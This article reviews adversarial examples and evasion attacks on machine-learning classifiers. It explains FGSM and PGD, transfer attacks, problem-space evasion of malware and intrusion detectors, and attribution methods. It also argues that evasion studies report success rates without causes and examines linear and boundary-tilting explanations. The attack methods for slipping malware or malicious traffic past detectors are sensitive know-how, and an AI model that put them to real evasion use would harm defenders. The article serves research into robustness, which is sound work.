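# Why evasion research rarely explains adversarial examples, and the attempts to explain why perturbed inputs are misclassified

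## Adversarial examples, evasion attacks and what an explanation must answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. An evasion attack uses such changes against a trained model. For example, a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter, or a malware author pads a program so that a detector passes it as harmless. The problem is older than deep learning, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to produce such inputs for neural networks, and one of them, Christian Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial example". Producing these inputs has since become routine, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not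 Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found no consensus on the underlying mechanism.

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. The model receives the input as a row of numbers called input features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, the bytes of a file, or the duration of a network connection. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Detectors with two classes often use a threshold instead. The detector in *PhantomCall* (2026), a paper on Windows malware, computes the probability that a program is malicious and flags the program if that probability reaches a threshold that depends on the deployment.

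Each possible input to a classifier can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per input feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the surfaces between them are its decision boundary. An adversarial example is close to the original input but on the wrong side of the boundary. Changing a detector's threshold moves the boundary, so whether a modified program counts as evasive depends partly on a setting independent of what the model learned.

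### The formal definition

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition. Let δ be the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to x. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x + \delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon,$$

while the true class of x + δ remains that of x. In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must equal one particular class that the attacker has chosen. The number ε is a budget for the size of the perturbation, and p fixes how to measure that size. With the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single input feature; with the ℓ2 norm, it is ordinary straight-line distance. For a sense of scale, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier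 of the time, with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store.

The condition on the true class is hard to check. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, state it using three labels: the model's, a human observer's and the true one. All three agree on the original input, and on the adversarial example only the model's is wrong. With images, researchers usually keep ε small and assume that the condition holds. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, arguing that people can still read the digits. Stevinson and colleagues avoided the assumption in part of their work by building an artificial task in which the correct class is the group of numbers with the largest sum, so they could recompute the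 true class after every perturbation.

For malware, Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, instead require that a malicious program still behave maliciously after the change. The size of δ is a poor guide to whether it will, because altering one byte can break a program, while adding thousands of unused bytes to the end of a file may leave its behavior unchanged.

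### How an attack finds the perturbation

Developers train a neural network by minimizing a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. They compute how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters and adjust the parameters to lower it. In a gradient attack, the attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes how the loss changes with each input feature (the gradient of the loss with respect to the input), and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

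The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step. It raises an input feature by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

The method came from the hypothesis that neural networks behave too much like linear models. Although the method is crude, it made a neural network from 2014 misclassify 89.4% of perturbed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The share of perturbed inputs that a model misclassifies is called the attack success rate, or the evasion rate in some papers.

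Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y))\right).$$

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which moves the input back to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step goes beyond it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at nearly the same loss, which led the researchers to conjecture that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. But the perturbations were far apart, with angles of close to 90° between them. A single image can therefore have many unrelated adversarial perturbations, and an explanation that fits one may not fit the rest. Neither method explains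 the misclassification, because the gradient gives only the direction in which the loss rises fastest, not the reason it rises there.

An attacker needs access to the model to compute its gradients. NIST separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model in full, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. In security work, for instance, the attacker may know how a detector computes its input features without knowing the model itself. Black-box attackers can use repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent techniques, to estimate a useful direction in which to perturb an input. They can also train their own stand-in for the target, called a surrogate, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the target. Examples that also fool the target are said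 to transfer.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker needs little access to the target model. They trained a logistic regression surrogate from 800 queries to the target and used it to make adversarial examples. A classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of these examples, and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%. Transfer between types of model was uneven. Depending on which type of model the adversarial examples came from, a decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of them, and a deep neural network between 0.82% and 38.27%.

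Those models were small, but attacks also transfer to current commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images perturbed using CLIP models, which are public and relate images to text, mislead closed production models. A screenshot of such an image is enough to manipulate a reverse image search. But not all attacks transfer this readily. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations have similar enough geometry.

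Actual attackers may not use optimization at all. In one case that NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples on which a commercial phishing-page detector was uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had apparently used only simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

### Changing numbers and changing real objects

Much of the evidence on evasion comes from malware classifiers, which sort programs into malicious and benign, and network intrusion detectors, which do the same for traffic, commonly from flow records. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) describes a flow as one network connection whose behavior over time the system summarizes as statistics.

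In both settings, a conversion step turns the real object into the model's input. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of numerical vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ converts an object z, such as an app, into a vector φ(z). A feature-space attack changes only the vector, while a problem-space attack changes the app itself, which must still run.

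The distinction matters little for images, whose pixels are both the object and the input features, but it matters a great deal for software because φ usually has no inverse. An attacker may know which vector would fool the detector and still have no way to write a program that produces it. For example, most input features of Android malware detectors are binary, as *REPLICANT* (2026) explains, and record whether an app contains a certain permission or call to the operating system. Switching a feature from 0 to 1 means adding the corresponding code, while switching it from 1 to 0 may mean removing something the malware needs.

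Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that any problem-space attack has to specify:

- which transformations of the object the attacker can make;
- which behavior the object must keep;
- how the object stays plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code, the changes must survive.

They also point out that adding code to change one input feature tends to change others, which they call side-effect features. The perturbation that reaches the model then differs from the one the attacker planned, and an explanation has to account for every change, including the unplanned ones.

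*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that in network traffic, time, byte counts and packet counts often depend on one another, and many values have a fixed meaning in a protocol. A perturbation that changes these features independently can describe traffic that no computer could send. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) changed flow records without enforcing protocol rules, so they treat their successful evasions as a weakness of the model and do not claim that an attacker could generate the traffic.

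Success rates in feature space therefore tend to overestimate the practical threat, as *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out for intrusion detection. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) likewise notes that changes to a real program cannot reach some parts of the feature space. *Phantomware* (2026) proves that no attack algorithm can guarantee an evasive variant for every pair of malware sample and detector, because the detector may catch every variant that still works. This result is correct but weak, since a detector that flags every program as malware is enough to prove it. Problem-space attacks do succeed against actual detectors. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically generated working apps that evaded both DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app.

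An explanation of a feature-space evasion can be correct about the model even if it concerns a region of the space that no real program or connection occupies.

### Attribution

The most common tool for explaining a single prediction is attribution, which scores each input feature by its estimated contribution to that prediction. Attributions are therefore local explanations, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behavior in general. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computed; looking plausible to a person is not enough. Vadillo and colleagues cite several studies in which attributions proved unreliable.

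Gradient methods need the least computation. They take the derivative of a class score with respect to each input feature, and a large derivative means the score is sensitive to that feature. FGSM uses almost the same quantity. If a gradient attribution highlights the features that a gradient attack changed most, they agree partly because they are computed in similar ways. Related methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backward through the network and compare the input with a reference input.

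*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME switches off random parts of the input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that was 94% accurate at separating posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. LIME attributed one prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, and accuracy alone would not have revealed this. For images, graying out whole patches is a much larger change than a typical adversarial perturbation, so LIME may miss what happens at the smaller scale.

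SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory. It treats the input features as players who cooperate to produce the model's output, and divides that output among them by their Shapley values. Write F for the set of all input features and v(S) for the model's output when only those in the subset S are known. The Shapley value of input feature i is

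$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The difference in parentheses is what i adds to the output when it joins S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is thus the average contribution of i over all orderings of the input features.

Suppose a malware detector outputs 0 when given neither of two input features A and B, 0.1 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the output over the two possible orders. A adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.35. B adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55. The two values sum to 0.9, the full output.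 Separately, A and B add only 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the remaining 0.5 appears only when both are present. The Shapley value splits that 0.5 evenly between them, so a reader who sees only 0.35 and 0.55 cannot tell that more than half of the output depended on the combination.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that if a model changes so that an input feature contributes more, that feature's attribution must not fall. Computing the values exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with every additional input feature, so SHAP methods estimate them. Many of these methods also assume that the input features are independent, which fits flow records poorly because a change in the number of packets usually also changes the number of bytes.

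### Three questions and three tests

"Why does the attack work?" can mean several things. Someone may want to know why a model misclassified a particular input. An attribution, which lists the pixels or bytes that mattered most, is an attempt to answer that, but it does not explain why adversarial examples exist for nearly every neural network that researchers have examined. A general argument for their existence may not identify the perturbation that works on a given image. A further question is why adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. If they resulted from accidents in the first model's training, a second model with different accidents should resist them.

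Gorton and Lewis want an explanation to cover more than why adversarial examples exist and transfer between models. They also want it to explain why perturbations look like noise, and why adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, has a high cost and makes models easier to interpret. Finally, it should explain why a model trained on adversarial examples with the wrong labels can, surprisingly, still classify ordinary inputs correctly.

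It is easy to tell a plausible story about any of these after the fact. Three tests help to separate such stories from explanations.

One test of an explanation is whether it predicts which perturbations will work. Stevinson and colleagues attribute vulnerability to overlap between the concepts a network represents internally. For a small artificial network, they used this overlap to calculate which perturbation should be most effective, then compared it with those found by PGD. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0.00 for random perturbations. This is a strong result, but it comes from a setting simple enough to permit the calculation.

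Another test is whether removing the proposed cause removes the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis, who propose the same cause, could vary it directly in toy models, and vulnerability generally rose and fell with it. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could only compare versions with different amounts of adversarial training and look for indirect signs that the overlap had shrunk. The test has to start by changing the proposed cause, because a defense can work without anyone knowing why. Adversarial training cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that drop alone does not show what had been wrong with the network. An attack's success rate can also fall only because the attack was too weak. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defenses that stronger attacks then broke, so a convincing test needs an adaptive attack,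 one designed with knowledge of the defense.

Finally, an explanation should hold for models other than the one it was based on. Depth, for example, cannot be the whole cause, because FGSM also produced an error rate of 99.9% on a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that their mechanism is sufficient, but not necessary, to make a model vulnerable, so other models may be vulnerable for other reasons.

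## Why evasion studies report success rates and rarely causes

In a typical evasion study, researchers train one or more detectors on a public dataset, perturb malicious inputs and report how far the detectors' accuracy falls. This shows that the detectors are vulnerable but rarely shows why, because an attack success rate only measures how often inputs are misclassified, and very different weaknesses can produce the same rate.

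### A typical study

Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) followed this design in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained 11 types of model on two public datasets, NSL-KDD and the newer UNSW-NB15. They identified the input features an attacker could change without breaking the traffic, 29 in NSL-KDD and 23 in UNSW-NB15, and changed them in four ways. Two were optimization methods, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization, which generate many candidate perturbations and repeatedly improve on the best ones. The third was a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce records that a second network classifies as benign. The fourth, a random search, was the baseline. It raised up to 15 values per record at random and kept the best of 250 attempts.

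The two optimization methods searched for records that a combination of four of the models would classify as benign, so evading the other seven depended on transfer. Alhajjar and colleagues did not try to keep the perturbations small, because people do not inspect traffic records as they do images. Some of the perturbed records may therefore be far from the originals, which would make them adversarial examples only in a loose sense.

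The table gives the percentage of malicious records that five of the models classified as benign, along with the average for all 11.

| Model | NSL-KDD, unmodified | NSL-KDD, random search | NSL-KDD, particle swarm | UNSW-NB15, unmodified | UNSW-NB15, random search | UNSW-NB15, particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 46.9 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| Support vector machine | 35.8 | 46.4 | 94.4 | 0.4 | 77.7 | 96.9 |
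| Random forest | 37.8 | 45.5 | 34.0 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 9.6 |
| Gradient boosting | 32.0 | 33.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| Logistic regression | 37.6 | 36.6 | 14.2 | 2.5 | 88.8 | 87.0 |
| Average of 11 models | 36.8 | 58.3 | 57.1 | 5.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Researchers still use the same design. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors on traffic from internet-connected devices, using FGSM and PGD. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 99.98% of unmodified records correctly, but only about 27% after perturbations with an ε of 0.01. A convolutional neural network was still 95.5% accurate at the same ε.

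### What a success rate leaves out

An evasion success rate means little without the detector's miss rate on unmodified attacks. On NSL-KDD, the 11 detectors missed an average of 36.8% of unmodified malicious records. The genetic algorithm raised this to 65.9%. Because the attack added only 29 percentage points, the 65.9% figure alone would greatly overstate its effect. On UNSW-NB15, the same method raised the average from 5.0% to 73.7%, so the perturbations accounted for nearly all of the evasion. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) handles this well by reporting, next to each success rate, how much of the attack the detector flagged before it was modified. Where that amount is zero, the detector had already missed the attack.

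The success rate also doesn't show whether the attack's method mattered. On both datasets, random search did about as well on average as particle swarm optimization, and all four methods exceeded 91% against decision trees. A decision tree compares one input feature at a time with a threshold, so large arbitrary increases may be enough to send a record down a different branch. If so, the weakness has little to do with carefully chosen directions in input space. Following perturbed records through the trained tree would test this, but Alhajjar and colleagues left the models' internal workings to future work.

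Some of the perturbations made malicious traffic easier to detect. All four methods lowered the evasion rate against logistic regression on NSL-KDD. The most extreme results were for gradient boosting, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees. Particle swarm optimization cut the evasion rate against gradient boosting from 32.0% to 1.0% on NSL-KDD but raised it from 0.6% to 98.1% on UNSW-NB15. Gradient boosting is therefore not inherently robust or fragile. Something about the data or the modifiable input features must have made the difference, but the evasion rates don't show what it was.

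An attack usually changes several input features at once, and Amich and Eshete argue that the aggregate success rate doesn't show what each change did. Suppose an attacker changes ten features of a malicious program and the detector then classifies it as benign. One change may have caused the misclassification by itself, while others pushed the prediction back toward "malicious". Amich and Eshete developed metrics to find such cases, and they warn that a high success rate can give a false sense of how well the attack strategy works.

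Averages also hide differences between kinds of malicious traffic. Raj and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. Under similar perturbations, the score fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses, but by only 0.04% for brute-force password guessing.

A perturbed attack that passes the detector may no longer be an attack. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari et al. (2025) perturbed malicious messages on cars' internal networks and tested six detectors. The share of attacks detected fell by up to 85%, but in several cases the perturbation had made the message resemble an untampered one. A detector that passes such a message may be correct, yet the message would still count as a successful evasion. Longari et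 al. left it to future work to determine whether the attacks kept their intended effect.

Finally, a success rate applies to one trained version of a model. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) retrained three detectors daily and attacked them with gradients from the current model or from earlier ones. Accuracy dropped sharply with current gradients but stayed above 90% for all three detectors with gradients one day old, even though the retraining data contained no adversarial examples. The researchers suggest that retraining shifts the model's weights, so the old perturbations no longer point across the decision boundary. That would make the perturbations specific to one set of weights. This fits poorly with the evidence that adversarial examples often transfer between models, and success rates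 alone cannot resolve the conflict.

### Two attacks with the same success rate

The cause of an evasion matters to a defender. Suppose a team builds a dataset by recording attacks from a single laboratory machine and benign traffic from office computers. The laboratory machine uses a different operating system, which gives its packets a different "time to live", a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. A detector trained on this dataset learns to identify attacks by the counter's value. An attacker who sets it to the usual office value evades the detector 90% of the time.

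Suppose another team has recorded its data carefully. Its detector recognizes infected computers because they contact the attacker's server at regular intervals, a real property of this malware. An attacker who adds random delays between contacts also evades detection 90% of the time.

The two studies would report the same number, but their detectors need different repairs. The team with the time-to-live problem should remove that input feature or record the data again. Its detector had learned to recognize a laboratory machine, so it would probably have performed badly on another network even without an attacker. The team with the timing detector cannot simply remove the timing information, because it is real evidence of infection. It could train the detector on delayed traffic as well, or look for signs of infection that the attacker cannot change as easily.

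Flawed recordings are a problem in this field. In a talk on reusing datasets at a 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, Giovanni Apruzzese pointed out that even standard benchmark datasets have documented flaws, and that many papers give very little information about how their data was collected and processed. The talk is included in *Security of Machine Learning*, the seminar report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues.

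The random forest of Raj and colleagues may be an example. They attribute its collapse to the abrupt boundaries created by decision-tree thresholds, which a small perturbation can cross. But their 30 input features include an identifier and a timestamp for each flow. If the dataset's creators ran each type of attack in its own block of time, the forest could have learned to tell attacks apart by timestamp. A small change to the timestamp could then move a record into the wrong block. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain both the near-perfect accuracy and the sudden fall. The first explanation is a reason to choose another type of model, while the second is a reason to delete two columns of data. Retraining the forest without the identifier and the timestamp, then repeating the attack, would help to decide between them.

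### The evidence for the gap

Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that all of their models are vulnerable but that it is not clear why some resist better than others. Zhang, Han and colleagues write in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) that earlier attacks on intrusion detectors explain neither why adversarial examples exist nor why they transfer. Raj and colleagues (2026) write that prior studies show that attacks succeed but rarely examine what makes some models more robust than others.

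Reviews of the field reflect the same priorities. In *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) tabulate the attacker's knowledge, target model, dataset and limitations of 16 attack studies. The limitations include outdated data, unrealistic traffic and too little detail about how the attacker obtains information. The table does not record whether a study explained its results, although they write that poor understanding of root causes makes defenses harder to find. In *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*, Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024) selected studies by criteria such as type of attack, attacker's knowledge, defense and dataset, none of which concerns causes. elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed attacks published from 2022 onward and judged them by whether a real attacker could carry them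 out.

Researchers say that evasion studies rarely explain their results, but no review appears to have counted how many do. Amich and Eshete, Zhang and colleagues, and Raj and colleagues also had a reason to stress this gap, because they were introducing their own analyses. The admission by Alhajjar and colleagues is stronger evidence because it concerns their own results, but it covers only one study.

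*Are We There Yet?* (2025) is one partial exception. It examines detectors that represent a network as a graph, with computers as points and connections as lines between them. An attacker can try to hide malicious activity from such a detector by adding connections. On one dataset, adding two was enough to hide every attack event. The added connections that hid the attack best were those the detector itself classified as attacks, while those it classified as normal hid little. This suggests, oddly, that a less accurate detector could be harder to evade. The finding identifies which added connections were effective, which a success rate does not, but it does not explain why they were.

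Explanation methods have not yet supplied the causes that evasion studies leave out. In their summary of the Dagstuhl seminar, Biggio and colleagues write that understanding how explanations can help assess the security of a learning algorithm is an open and challenging problem. They are concerned with whether a model has learned meaningful patterns or accidental correlations, which is also the difference between the two invented attacks.

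### Why studies stop at the rate

One likely reason evasion studies rarely explain their results is that they can show a detector is vulnerable without doing so. The claim that a detector withstands small perturbations covers every possible input, so a single counterexample refutes it. This reason is inferred from the design of the studies, and the researchers do not give it.

At the Dagstuhl seminar, Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor argued that pressure to publish leads researchers in this area to focus on numbers more than on the quality of their work. A working group there added that papers about attacks on real systems attract few citations, because once the developer fixes the system, other researchers can no longer reproduce the attack and try to outperform it. Researchers can keep competing on public benchmarks, where each new study can try to beat earlier success rates. An explanation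 has no comparable score, which may make it less attractive to publish, although the working group did not draw that conclusion.

The same group noted that most deployed systems are closed to researchers, who may not know whether a successful attack exploited the machine learning model or a fault in another part of the system. This is a good reason for not explaining attacks on commercial products, but it does not excuse most of the literature. Researchers mostly run their evaluations on benchmarks, as the group also complained. Alhajjar and colleagues trained all 11 of their models themselves and could have inspected any of them.

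Tree-based models present a more technical obstacle because they have no gradients. A tree's output stays constant until an input feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. Zhang and colleagues point out that intrusion detection relies heavily on these models. Ennaji and colleagues describe a common workaround, in which researchers use a neural network as a surrogate. But the gradient shows what the surrogate is sensitive to, and the trees may have failed for another reason. Explanation does not always require gradients, however. A person can read a single decision tree as a list of comparisons, though following a record through a random forest of 100 to 200 trees, the size Raj and colleagues used, takes more work.

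Researchers also lack an agreed test for explanations. Another Dagstuhl working group could not say how an explanation should respond to an evasion attack. The explanation might be expected to barely change, since the input has barely changed, but a drastic change would be more useful if the predicted class has flipped, because it would expose the attack. The group proposed six properties that explanations for security should have. One is that removing the input features an explanation identifies as important should cause a large drop in accuracy. Another is that the same input and model should always produce the same explanation, and some widely used methods fail this condition because they rely on random sampling. Without an agreed test, researchers have no accepted way to show that an explanation is right. This probably discourages them from trying to explain attacks, but the working group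 did not say so.

### Warnings without a theory

An attack can be a valid warning even if nobody knows why it works. Alhajjar and colleagues advise against using decision trees and support vector machines for intrusion detection. The evidence is good for decision trees, since four different attack methods exceeded 91% success on two datasets that share few input features. It would be a mistake for a network operator to wait for a theory before acting on that result.

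It is hard to know how widely a warning about a type of model applies. The advice on support vector machines is weaker because the generative adversarial network evaded them only 22% of the time on UNSW-NB15. For random forests, the results conflict. Raj and colleagues saw theirs collapse and recommend convolutional networks instead, whereas the random forest of Alhajjar and colleagues resisted all four methods better than the average model on UNSW-NB15. The two studies used different data, attacks and perturbation sizes, any of which might explain the conflict. An operator with a random forest on a third network cannot tell which result applies without knowing what caused the failures.

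Researchers who worked on images looked for explanations from the start, so the complaint about missing causes does not apply to all adversarial research. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the perturbations were an accident of one network's training, and found that the same perturbation could fool a network trained on different data. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed their linear hypothesis a year later, and Zhang and colleagues list several other theories, one of which they adapt to network traffic. Such theories need separate evidence for traffic because, as Ennaji and colleagues point out, the dependencies among its input features limit where adversarial examples can occur.

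## Explanations from the geometry of the input space

A classifier can label nearly every ordinary input correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to each one. The oldest explanations of adversarial examples try to account for this by the shape of the boundary and the number of dimensions of the input space. Researchers developed these explanations mainly on images.

### From scattered pockets to linear models

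Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, guessed that adversarial examples might be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet so densely scattered that one lies near every ordinary input, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, constructed such a classifier, which is supposed to separate positive from negative numbers but misclassifies every rational number. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier makes no errors on a random test set, although there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every test number. It is hard to see why training would produce such a rule. Szegedy and colleagues suggested only that deep networks are highly nonlinear. They also computed upper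 bounds on how much each layer of a network can amplify a change to its input, but these bounds can only rule out adversarial examples if they are small, and large bounds don't show that adversarial examples exist.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that networks are too linear. They moved an image of a digit along the FGSM direction and recorded the network's score for each class. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong prediction persisted over a wide range of ε. For that image, at least, the errors filled a broad region rather than a tiny pocket.

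The argument starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, a perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ:

$$w \cdot (x + \delta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta.$$

Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means "cat", a negative score means "dog", and a picture of a cat has a score of 2. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but 10,000 of them lower it by 5. The score falls from 2 to −3, and the predicted class becomes "dog".

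Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.05 at random, about half of the moves raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. With n inputs and weights of size m, the worst perturbation changes the score by εmn, and random signs change it by about εm√n. This explains why a model can withstand noise but fail on a perturbation no larger than the noise, and why training on noise is a poor defense. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy digits, the error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for ordinary training.

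Neural networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. For comparison, they tested a network of radial basis function units, each of which responds only to inputs near a particular point. FGSM still produced an error rate of 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%. Deeper networks designed to resist perturbation in a similar way were hard to train.

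### Objections to linearity

Tanay and Griffin object that the number of inputs cancels out. The change in the score grows in proportion to n, but so does the score itself, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. To test this, they enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. They needed a change of about 0.16 per pixel to make either classifier misclassify 99% of the digits, although the larger images had 50 times as many pixels.

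The cat example shows why. A score of 2 from 10,000 weights of size 0.01 means that the inputs agree with their weights by 0.02 on average, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. The perturbation succeeds because it changes each input by 0.05, which is more than 0.02. With 40,000 inputs and the same average agreement, the clean score would be 8 and the perturbation would change it by 20, so the attacker would still need to change each input by more than 0.02. The model is vulnerable because the evidence in each input is weaker than a change that nobody would notice. Having many inputs matters indirectly, because it lets a model classify accurately from such weak evidence, which adds up across inputs while their natural variation largely cancels out.

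If this is right, a linear model with strong evidence in each input should have no adversarial examples, and Tanay and Griffin built such a model. In their artificial task, the left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images per class learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. The shortest way to change its output is to turn the right half from black to white, which also changes the image's true class. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples.

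They also doubt that linear models and deep networks fail in the same way. The perturbations that fool a linear digit classifier are easy to see and look roughly like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. Those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) directly tested whether networks are linear near an image. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into pieces and is exactly linear within each. They computed every piece on the straight line from an image to the version perturbed by FGSM. The line crossed many pieces, and on one dataset it typically crossed 1.36 times as many per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

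That alone would not refute the linear explanation, since neighboring pieces could have almost the same slope. So Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found that they differed by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to be robust were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. If too much linearity caused adversarial examples, one would expect robust networks to be less linear, though the researchers leave open whether linearity is a cause or a result of the robustness.

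The measurements refute the claim that the slope stays constant, but part of the linear explanation still holds. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so when it succeeds, the many small changes it makes must add up along the line, even though the slope varies greatly.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted. Images in a dataset vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which they hardly vary need not change how the model classifies ordinary images.

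Suppose inputs have two features. The first is about 1 for one class and about −1 for the other, and the second is almost exactly 0 for both. A model that classifies by the sign of the first feature separates the classes perfectly, and an attacker has to move an input by about 1 to cross the boundary. A model that adds ten times the second feature to the first and classifies by the sign of the sum also separates them perfectly, so no test on ordinary data would distinguish the two models. But an input lies only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the second model's boundary, and the shortest way across runs almost entirely along the second feature.

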